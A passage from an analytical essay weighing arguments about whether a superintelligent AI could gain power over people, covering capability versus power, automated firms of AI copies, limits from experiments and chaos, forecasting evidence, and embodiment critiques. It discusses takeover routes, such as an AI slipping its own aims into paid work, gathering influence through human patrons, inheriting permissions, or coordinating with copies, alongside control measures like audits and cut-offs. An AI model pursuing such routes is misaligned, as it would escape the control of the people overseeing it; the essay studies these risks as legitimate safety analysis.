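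Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Nearly all of Bob's advantage comes from what other people worked out and passed on, and from the banks, messages and markets through which he deals with them. Grace adds that today's geniuses live much like everybody else. Someone twice as smart as any other human could just buy more of the technology that everyone else buys, and would not get technology twice as good.

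She thinks people often confuse what a human can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect a system somewhat smarter than a person to produce still better weapons by itself.

Grace notes that some knowledge isn't on the internet, because people pick it up from habit and custom or because it is built into a factory. But she guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so they would be at least as likely to outdo us. She argues more firmly that if an AI system's wages go to its owner, the system gathers no resources however good its work is, unless it slips its own aims into the work. For example, it could write an advertisement that sells shampoo and also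 slightly furthers one of its own goals.

### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer not to talk about intelligence at all. They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that our bodies and brains differ little from those of our distant ancestors, but our tools and knowledge let us change the planet's climate. By this measure, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

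Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an AI system should be compared with a human who also has AI. In chess this makes no difference, because the human can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves, but they think few real tasks are like chess. They make two predictions that experiments can test: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

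Narayanan and Kapoor argue that losing control of AI would take two steps: capable systems would have to acquire a lot of power and then use it against us. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that the first step will happen, so they work on giving systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to prevent the first step. They propose familiar methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access its task requires.

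*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a system could not remove many of these limits by improving itself, because they lie outside the system. A cleverer program would still lack permission to sign for the company. This is right, but the limits won't be there if companies give their systems every permission. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. The original essay also leaves out military AI, which is a big omission in an argument about power because a system that controlled weapons would have less need of anyone's consent.

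### Copies as an organisation

If power comes from organisation, an AI system might supply its own. Patel described how in an earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, although he was only 25% sure that it was roughly right. Because AI workers are digital, he argues, a company could train one excellent engineer and copy it a million times, along with its skills and unspoken know-how, or copy a whole team that worked well together. Copies of one chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, check every piece of code and handle every negotiation. The central system could later absorb what the copies had learned, which no human boss can do with an employee's memories.

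Patel thinks this would solve an old problem in firms, that employees have aims of their own. He still expects very large firms to face some limits, because they can lose touch with what customers want, and profits and losses would keep correcting them. Shareholders would also find it hard to supervise a management that knew everything about the business when they knew almost nothing.

Another reader of Patel's 2026 essay pointed out that one AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share memories. This weakens the contrast between automated firms and a single scheming AI. If every employee of a firm is a copy of the same model with the same goals, it may not matter much whether we call it a firm or a single mind. Patel's argument counts against an AI acting alone, but an AI with enough computers could work with copies of itself.

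The most impressive example so far is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce speeds that grow without limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. They found a proof in about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, or roughly three per agent per hour. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

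This is a good answer to part of Grace's argument. She is right that a society's achievements need something the size of a society, but a company put together something the size of a small town in less than a week. It spent almost no time recruiting and training the staff, compared with the years that the Manhattan Project needed.

However, people helped organise the agents. OpenAI says its staff moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler result, and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. The staff later used a coding tool to collect each group's most useful insights and passed them to the others. The group that found the solution had this guidance. OpenAI also paid for the computers, and its executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). To run such a workforce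 for itself, an AI system would first have to earn or steal that much money, or persuade someone to provide it. Mathematics also suits large teams of agents unusually well, because a computer can check the result.

Teams of agents do worse when nobody is clearly responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment priced at $4,000 and discharge at $500. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating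 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many patients with sepsis to leave untreated and how far to exceed the budget.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability was thus a poor guide to how its teams would behave.

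Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix the harm if they did notice. Once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, the average advantage of single agents on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

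Nine copies of a model evidently do not work together as a single mind would. The copies had no conflicting goals, but the work still went wrong because each kept to its own part. This counts against the simplest version of Patel's picture, although the firms he describes would also merge their workers' memories, while these agents shared only files and instructions. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. A competent human manager might have thought of this, so diffusion of responsibility is unlikely to hold back AI organisations for long. All five models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently.

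In both cases, humans set the goal and designed the organisation. These cases show that AI can staff a large organisation, but not that it can found one against the wishes of the people who own the computers.

### Authority that people hand over

AI systems may not have to take authority, since people may give it to them because they benefit from doing so. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, describes an interview in which Narayanan, one of the leading defenders of human control, seemed to expect chief executives to leave most or all of their big decisions to AI fairly soon. If the description is fair, he expects humans to exercise rather little of that control.

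Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable, so the market will favour keeping humans in charge, though they admit there will be a constant temptation to let AI handle whole tasks. Grace adds that employers have reason to avoid workers whose values they cannot check. These restraints work best while AI systems make visible mistakes. If a system has run a company well for five years, the board will probably stop checking its decisions, even though that record is little evidence of what the system would do with more power.

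The board would still have the formal right to dismiss it. But by then the human managers who knew the business might have retired, leaving the shareholders in the position Patel describes. The board's right would be less useful if nobody else could do the job.

Power that people grant can also be transferred. An AI system can't own a company in its own name, but a human partner can own one for it and use money to buy advertising, lobbyists and more computers. A new system can also inherit an older one's position. During the Navier–Stokes effort, the staff switched the agents to a better-trained version of OpenAI's model when it became available, and the new model took over work the old one had begun. A company that replaces one AI assistant with a newer one will often pass on the old one's accounts and permissions, so the new assistant has a trusted position from its first day.

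An AI system may find it easiest to gain power through human allies. A minister who privately relied on its advice might rise faster than her rivals, and the system would gain influence as she rose. The system need not trick her, because she benefits too. Like Cromwell, it could lose everything if its patron turned against it, but it could have thousands of patrons at once. Its skill with people would determine whether it could keep them when their interests diverged from its own.

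### What the view rules out

If these critics are right, a lone thinker cannot take over the world through intelligence alone. A single system with no copies, money or allies would be in Alice's position or, at best, Trevithick's. The exception is a mind so far ahead of humans that it would not need their institutions, as in the nanotechnology example. Passwords and title deeds would offer little protection against such a mind. How likely this is depends on how much anyone can achieve by thinking, which is more a question about the physical world than about politics.

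Under this view, AI could still gain control gradually. Patel's automated firms, for example, would win customers and contracts one at a time, with some human agreeing to each step. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, thinks AI could take many decades or even hundreds of years to become dominant, if it ever does. He is no less concerned about what sort of future that would be, since a slow transition could also permanently entrench one set of values. But he thinks people may have a better chance of influencing a slow transition than a fast one.

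## The view that the world limits what better thinking can achieve

Some critics think that even an AI system with money, allies and thousands of copies of itself would fall short of dominance, because thinking can only achieve so much. Experiments and factories take time, some outcomes are unpredictable, and opponents change their methods when they start to lose. A system that got round one of these limits could still run into another.

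### Experiments take time

Hosu gives the example of physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, who are limited by their sensors, their disk space and the number of experiments they can run in a day. More colliders would help, but building them takes rare metals and factories, which also need raw materials. A perfect intelligence could analyse all the data and might still have to wait four days for a shipment of niobium from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Hosu therefore expects better thinking to speed science up somewhat, but not to make discoveries come faster and faster.

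Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, makes this argument exact. Engineers use it to work out how much faster a program will run if extra processors help with only part of its work. For a scientific project, let x be the share of the time that goes on anything other than thinking, and let s be how many times faster the thinking becomes. A project that used to take one year now takes x + (1 − x)/s years, so it speeds up by a factor of

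$$\frac{1}{x + (1-x)/s}$$

which can never exceed 1/x.

If deliveries and experiments take up 30% of a project's time, and faster thinking shortens only the rest, then thinking ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of about 2.7. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the project to 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307 of its original length, a speed-up of about 3.3. However fast the thinking gets, a ten-year project still takes at least three years.

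The share of work that better thinking cannot speed up varies widely between fields. In pure mathematics it is close to zero, which is one reason OpenAI's agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem in days. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years even if a genius designs it.

Hosu also argues from the history of physics. In the early twentieth century, most theoretical physicists came from a small group of fairly rich European and American men. He estimates that the pool of potential scientists has since grown at least 100-fold, yet physics has been relatively stagnant for 70 years, except where large and expensive experiments have led to progress. This is limited evidence about what better thinking could achieve, because adding more scientists doesn't make any of them think better. But if large experiments really were the exception, physics may lack data more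 than ideas.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's law treats x as fixed, but Yudkowsky thinks a good enough thinker would need fewer experiments, so the waiting would shrink too. If better reasoning cut the waiting in the example by nine-tenths, the project would take 0.03 + 0.007 = 0.037 of its original time, a 27-fold speed-up.

His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. The stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit of information per second. After a month and a half, the roughly 4.2 million bits form a single picture. Two more follow at ten-year intervals. From these few pictures, people work out much of the physics of the world shown in them, which has more dimensions than ours. They conclude that the senders are running our universe as a simulation and are stupider and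 far slower than we are. Humanity eventually breaks out through the senders' internet, which takes half a billion years of human effort but only three of the senders' days.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the hypothesis it considered most likely. He accepts that one bit of evidence can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But at that rate 20 bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, so the limit on what can be learned from evidence could be very far above anything humans have managed.

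The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replies in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* that most of those bits are useless. A photograph from an expensive camera contains almost no information if the lens cap is on. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder, so a webcam couldn't detect the attraction. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built balance, a 160 kg ball and a case to keep out the wind to measure gravity between objects in a laboratory. If an AI had seen only apples, the simpler theory would be that things just fall. titotal accepts that an AI with all the data human physicists had could have reached their theories much faster, but doesn't accept that it could have skipped the experiments.

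In the apple example, titotal seems to be right. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story read the senders' physics papers and pay a stranger to mix some vials. But people have also badly overestimated how much data a task requires. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Current AI models learn from about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The records themselves helped, because they come from a physics-based model that scientists fitted to observations.

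To settle the dispute, researchers would have to count experiments instead of hours. They could give AI systems and human teams the same laboratory problem and count how many measurements each needs before it can predict results it hasn't seen. If the number keeps falling as models improve, Yudkowsky is right that x shrinks. If it levels off while the same models keep improving at mathematics, Hosu and titotal have the better case. Another test would be to train a model only on what physicists knew in 1904. Finding special relativity would be some evidence for Yudkowsky, but finding quantum mechanics would be much stronger evidence, because physicists already had most of the data for relativity, while quantum mechanics drew on two more decades of measurements.

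### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Some predictions would fail even with perfect thinking. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially, so almost everything measured at the start soon becomes useless for predicting it. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits how good any mind can be at some skills, because nobody can measure anything with perfect precision.

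Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs of radius R, which stand at least a distance L apart. Imagine two possible paths for the ball, separated by a tiny distance. Because the disc is curved, the two paths strike it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions, so they spread apart on the way to the next disc. If the gap between them is d₀ at the start, then after N bounces it is at least

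$$d_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N d_0$$

With discs of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, the gap between two possible paths of the ball grows at least fivefold at every bounce. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so one path might hit a disc squarely and the other miss it. Better instruments help very little, because measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, and below the width of an atom quantum mechanics limits the precision.

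The argument from chaos is a good reply to one kind of story about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a version in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, setting off a chain of events that ends with deadly nanofactories. No mind could plan this, because some step in the chain would depend on something chaotic.

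Good pinball players keep the ball in play for a very long time. As Heninger explains, they catch it on the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it back, so it spends little time among the discs. This weakens his claim that you can't plan a consistently good strategy if you can't predict what will happen. One reader of Heninger and Johnson similarly objected that people prepare for whatever weather comes, as well as trying to forecast it. An AI system that could check its results and correct course every day would need much less foresight than one that had to set everything up in advance. But it would also have to stay in contact with whatever it was trying to control, which would make the system easier to notice and stop.

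### Where the ceilings are

It is hard to say where the limit lies, even for weather forecasting. Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to produce forecasts for 2020 that kept some skill for 33 days. They used hindsight to do this, repeatedly comparing a forecast with the weather that followed and slightly adjusting its starting conditions to reduce the error. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than ordinary ones. So there are starting conditions from which GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month, but nobody knows how to find them in advance.

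Some of the improvement probably came from cancelling out GraphCast's own faults, because the same starting conditions reduced errors by only 21% at best in a second AI model. Such models may also be a poor guide to how predictable the real atmosphere is, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny errors do not grow in them as explosively as they should. The models can also run the weather backwards with some skill for 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of the air. When they ran a version of one model that advances in one-hour steps instead of one-day steps, errors grew more realistically, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Leaving out detail seems to improve the forecasts, so a clever forecaster can gain something by choosing which details to leave out.

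Politics and markets have no equations like those for pinball, so the best evidence comes from forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute used a statistical adjustment to make the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with humans as they performed in 2024, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. On Metaculus, another forecasting platform, professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) projects that the systems will catch up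 around June 2027.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) adds more direct evidence about ceilings. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. Of the 527 human and AI forecasters it had tested by 11 August 2026, none reliably beat that price, though the best AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. Perhaps the price already reflected nearly everything anyone could have known. But the result would be the same if AI had only just reached the level of the best humans and was about to pass it. If models improve at everything else for another two years and still can't beat the price, a low ceiling will look much more likely.

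### Long-range strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use unpredictability to argue that a scheming AI would have no decisive advantage. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software, from strategies that nobody can judge until years after adopting them. Intelligence helps a great deal with the first kind, but extra intelligence adds less and less to the second because the best available forecast soon becomes little better than a rule of thumb.

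Barak and Edelman imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run and staffed entirely by AI. The second firm's advantage would have to come from strategies too deep for a human to follow, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that makes sense only 20 moves later. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies often work outside chess, because the world is too unpredictable to plan long chains of moves and countermoves. They also doubt that a board would trust a plan it couldn't check. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they compare AI with humans who also have AI, and they think humans with short-term AI might be able to compete with AI that has long-term goals.

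Long-range strategy is also hard to teach. If a system gets its reward only after 100 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, it will succeed only about 0.6% of the time and have almost no successes to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, but a company can't relaunch last year's product to see what would have happened at a lower price.

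AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less over long horizons but doubts that the benefit falls close to zero, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and many things humans do badly aren't inherently unpredictable. It therefore thinks humans with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence.

The line between the two kinds of work is also less sharp than Barak and Edelman suggest. One of their readers pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work, so research can need long-range vision too. And much of what a chief executive does is short-range, such as hiring people, setting prices and dropping products that aren't selling. An AI that did each of these somewhat better might build a stronger company over ten years without planning that far ahead.

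### From 45% to 48%

The forum post *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* illustrates the worry about diminishing returns with a numerical example. If information is scarce, a superintelligence might only be able to choose an action with a 48% chance of success where a human would have chosen one with a 45% chance. The writer suspects that most important decisions are like this.

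For a single decision, three percentage points hardly matter. Over many decisions they matter a lot. Suppose two sides compete in 1,001 independent rounds and one of them wins each round with probability 0.52. Its chance of winning most of the rounds is

$$\sum_{k=501}^{1001} \binom{1001}{k} (0.52)^k (0.48)^{1001-k} \approx 0.90$$

With 101 rounds the chance would be about 66%, and with 11 rounds only about 55%. Casinos make their money from small advantages repeated over many bets, and the numbers in the post work the same way. If a human and an AI each tried 1,001 separate ventures, with success rates of 45% and 48%, the AI would finish with more successes about 91% of the time.

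Contests for power are rarely so numerous or so independent. A country may elect its leader only once every four or five years, and people who attempt a coup usually get one try. The rounds are also linked. A recession can ruin a party's chances in 50 districts at once. If the 1,001 rounds came in 11 blocks of 91, and one side won every round in a block, the favourite's chance of winning most of the rounds would fall from 90% to 55%. One round can also affect the next, since the loser may be imprisoned before it takes place. But such links can also help whoever is ahead, because the winner of the first round often has more money and allies for the second.

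Nobody can rehearse taking over the world. The essay *Limits to Learning* contrasts this with the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience within days by playing against itself. It could lose any number of games without consequence. An AI that tried to seize power and failed would probably alert everyone, and people might shut it down. But most people who have seized a country had never done it before. They learned from history and from smaller struggles, and an AI could do the same.

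Small advantages therefore help an AI much more if it gains power gradually, through thousands of sales, trades and negotiations, as Patel's automated firms would, than if it makes a single bid for control.

### Opponents adapt

A reader told Hosu that a superintelligence with an internet connection could hack anything and hold millions of charming phone conversations at once. Hosu replied that this assumes the superintelligence would face today's spam filters, or even those of 20 years ago. Nobody can reach the whole world by mass calling any more, because so many people have tried that defences have developed. He argues that the filters will be equally good by the time a superintelligence exists. He thinks intelligence mostly helps in contests against other intelligence, and that these contests tend to preserve the status quo.

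Something similar happens in financial markets, where AI Impacts notes that people have a strong incentive to look for patterns in prices and respond to them. A trader who discovers that a share always rises on Tuesdays will buy it on Monday, and when enough others do the same, the pattern disappears. A cleverer trader can profit from each new pattern for a while but can't rely on it lasting.

An opponent can also become unpredictable on purpose. In matching pennies, the coin game that chimpanzees play well, a player who tosses her coin wins half the time on average against any opponent, however intelligent. A guard who chooses his patrol route by rolling dice gets some of the same protection. But randomness doesn't help with everything, and a company that set its prices at random couldn't expect to stay in business.

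The weakness in Hosu's reply is that attack and defence need not improve at the same rate. If attackers double their abilities every year and defenders double theirs every two years, attackers who start level with defenders will be four times as capable as them after four years. Even when the rates are equal, a defence can reach users too late, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. An attacker may also need only one flaw, so defenders have to find them all. Hosu's equally good filters depend on defenders having AI as good as the attacker's, which they might not have if the attacker is a company's unreleased model that is far better than any other.

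Defenders have some advantages too. Banks and governments can usually afford more computers than a system in hiding. Barak and Edelman hope that humans with AI tools will greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as its designers specified. If the specification rules out a certain kind of break-in, extra intelligence won't help an attacker find one. But the proof covers only what the designers thought to specify, and it doesn't protect against an employee who gives away a password.

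If humans leave most of this defence to AI, they will also need to know whether it will actually defend them. A bank that defended itself with copies of the attacking system might get very little protection, however clever the copies were.

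## The view that understanding people requires a human body

Hosu's other reason for doubting that intelligence brings power is that he suspects only humans can understand other humans well. A superintelligent trader, for example, might try to get into a bank by imitating the sort of person the boss likes. Hosu doesn't expect this to work, because the trader would first have to understand the boss. If he is right, AI could be brilliant at everything else and still lack one of the skills in premise 2.

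### How to impress Joe

Hosu's argument has four steps:

1. To get anywhere in society, you have to know people, befriend them and get them to like you, and this takes an understanding of them.
2. Humans understand other people by using their own brains as a model. If you wonder how to impress Joe, you may decide to wear a blue tie, but the idea comes from trying to think as Joe does.
3. This is quick and accurate because Joe's brain and body resemble yours.
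4. A computer has no such resemblance, so it would have to simulate Joe from scratch, and the experiments and computing power might cost far too much.

Hosu stresses that this is a practical objection and has nothing to do with souls. As evidence for the third step, he says that watching someone prick a finger activates the same brain areas in you as in them. He also thinks people can predict their spouse's words better than a phone keyboard app with ten years of the spouse's writing. He estimates that this simulation takes a few seconds and a few milligrams of glucose, which is about right, since the brain uses roughly 120 grams a day, or 1.4 milligrams a second. As evidence for the fourth step, he says that nobody at the time of writing could run even a crude simulation of a tiny worm. *C. elegans*, the worm usually chosen for such simulations, has 302 neurons, while a human brain has about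 86 billion.

The first three steps seem mostly right, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. When you imagine how Joe will react to a tie, you use a rough idea of what he likes and what he finds pretentious, rather than simulating his neurons. A machine could get a rough idea in some other way. AI weather models, for example, forecast well without calculating the air's movement from physical laws.

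This reply shows that a machine needn't work like a brain to predict one, but it doesn't show that any machine predicts people well. Researchers would have to test that, and Hosu's example suggests how. They could give a language model ten years of a couple's messages and see whether the model or the spouse is better at guessing the next message. The model would be much harder to beat than a keyboard app.

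Using yourself as a model of other people also causes mistakes. People who love surprise parties sometimes throw them for friends who hate them. The less Joe resembles you in age, culture or temperament, the more likely you are to misjudge him. A system trained on the writing of many sorts of people might therefore do better than a human with strangers and worse with family. Researchers could check this prediction too.

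Influencing people may require even less understanding than predicting them does. A cuckoo chick gets a reed warbler to feed it for weeks, presumably without any idea of what it is like to be a warbler. Its call works because natural selection favored calls that got chicks fed. A system could influence people in much the same way by trying thousands of messages and keeping the ones that worked, with little understanding of why people responded to them.

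### Dreyfus on bodies and needs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued long before Hosu, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that intelligence depends on having a body. He started from perception. We don't recognise a melody by identifying each note and adding them up, he said, because the notes get their value from the melody. Similarly, if you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, the first mouthful tastes of neither, and you may want to spit it out. Once you realise it is milk, you can tell whether it is fresh or sour.

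Dreyfus thought that these expectations come from the body, and that they have three features no computer program had:

- They are partly indefinite. When you look at a house you expect it to have a back, but nothing very specific.
- They cover the whole before the parts, so they give the details their meaning, and the details can change them in turn.
- They carry over from one sense or limb to another. You can recognise a rough surface with your hand, your foot or your eyes.

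Dreyfus also thought that our needs organise what we notice. A machine checks its progress against a list of objectives now and then, whereas human concerns affect everything we perceive. He thought we could not list our needs, because we often discover what we needed only when we find it. He gives the example of a man who falls in love. The man did not need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he does, and everything else in his life takes on a new meaning.

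In a 2007 article, Dreyfus applied this to the problem of relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and a good bettor would see at once that either fact mattered. Dreyfus thought we can do this because we have learned our way around the world with our bodies. He concluded that a program would need a model of "a body very much like ours", with our desires, pains and cultural background, before it could learn what matters to us. He thought nobody had a real chance of building such a model.

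However, he did not think artificial people were impossible in principle. In 1972 he saw no reason why someone couldn't build an embodied agent out of components sufficiently like our own. His later book *Mind Over Machine* (1986) also says such an agent would need a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours. He was more worried that people would come to think of themselves as computers and grow to resemble them, and he ended one chapter of the 1972 book with the warning that "Our risk is not the advent of superintelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings."

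In 1972 Dreyfus thought further progress was unlikely on machines that type out what people say, because listeners hear the same sound waves as different words depending on the meaning they expect. He was clearly wrong about the progress, since phones now do this routinely. He was right that recognising speech takes context, but programs got that context without a body, from large numbers of recordings and texts. Language models also interpret each word using the words around it, so they have something like the second feature on his list. Dreyfus mainly criticised programs that followed explicit rules, and language models don't work that way.

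Dreyfus's point about needs has held up better, since language models don't get hungry. But to gain power over people, a system has to know what matters to them, not care about those things itself. A swindler can exploit a widow's loneliness without being lonely. Dreyfus could answer that the swindler at least knows what loneliness is like. It is hard to say how much anyone can learn about a feeling second-hand. People blind from birth use colour words much as everyone else does, because they have learned from conversation that tomatoes are red and that red can mean danger.

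If Dreyfus is right, language models should misjudge people most where the body matters most. They might be better at predicting how someone will take a pay cut than how a parent who has slept three hours will take a joke, and training on more text shouldn't help much with the tired parent. If the gap closes as models improve, second-hand knowledge of bodily experience is probably enough to understand people.

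*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) states a middle position in its title. Grounding usually means a connection between words and the things they stand for. A system might get this connection from cameras or other instruments without having anything like a human body.

### Landgrebe and Smith on conversation

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to be able to hold a conversation as humans do. They say that computers can only run mathematical models and that there can be no mathematical model of human conversation. They conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence.

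Landgrebe and Smith regard speaking as a bodily activity, like reaching for a cup. You feel your hand and the cup, and you adjust your movement. When Mary talks to Jack, she hears her own voice, watches his face, and adjusts what she says and sometimes what she wants. She also draws on what they call her identity, the habits, abilities and intentions she has acquired over her life. Machines have no identity in this sense, so Landgrebe and Smith expect conversations with them to always be static and rather lifeless.

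They describe three obstacles to training a machine to converse:

- No known type of mathematical model fits a conversation, partly because what comes next depends on everything that came before, and not just on the last remark.
- Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so there will never be enough data.
- People leave much of what they mean unsaid, and nobody can fully recover it from the words. Someone buying a used car, for example, watches the seller for signs of dishonesty.

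The dependence on earlier remarks has turned out to be a less serious problem than it looked in 2019, because language models take into account a long stretch of the preceding conversation. In August 2022, Smith still maintained in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later without such a revolution. The book announced by the university has a chapter called *Why Machines will Not Master Social Interaction*.

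Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put most of the weight on a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average across all cases. They borrow an example of a process without this property from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, your wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor across all gamblers, and the factor that a single gambler experiences over many rounds, are

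$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05, \qquad \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

So average wealth grows by 5% a round, even though almost every individual loses about 5% a round. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic too. They conclude that the situations a system encounters after training will never come from the same distribution as its training data, so good results in training don't guarantee good results afterward.

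To show that the past is a poor guide, Landgrebe and Smith need the further premise that human affairs keep producing situations unlike any before. Past cases can be informative even when a process is non-ergodic. Suppose a factory makes bent coins, each bent differently, and you pick one and toss it forever. The process is non-ergodic because your coin's long-run share of heads differs from the average across all coins. But someone who has tested a thousand of the factory's coins can still say a lot about the next thousand.

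That claim is partly true, but human politicians have the same problem, since they too have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human brains can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. They add that much of human behaviour depends on a practical intelligence that works below consciousness, for which no training data could exist. As materialists, they accept that a physical system does all this, but they don't think anyone could copy it, since that would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. As with Hosu's worm, it isn't clear why a machine would have to copy a brain to talk to a person.

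Their criticism of benchmarks is stronger. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, though they concede that a faulty test doesn't show that the ability is missing. They also think that rankings based on users' votes measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users. This criticism helps the other side, because a system seeking influence would want to be persuasive.

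Their 2019 paper also gives criteria that make the dispute testable. The machine would have to speak, see the other person, do more than answer questions, and keep up a conversation of any length. The human must also be able to pursue her own aims without making the special effort that people make with machines. Current systems can speak and see. The last criterion is much harder to meet, since people still sometimes have to rephrase their questions for chatbots. But a system could fail this criterion and still be good at getting people to do things.

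A related objection is that people pass on some knowledge only by talking. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed in the conversations of small, closed groups. Language models currently have no access to these conversations. This could matter a lot for power, because ministers and directors also settle many things in small groups and write little down. But the problem is lack of access, which a body wouldn't solve. A company could mostly solve it by letting an AI system listen to all its meetings.

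Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. By this she means, following the philosopher Martin Davies, a certain kind of internal structure that explains a system's behaviour. So a model could have such knowledge and still not know whom the committee trusts.

### Confiding in a program

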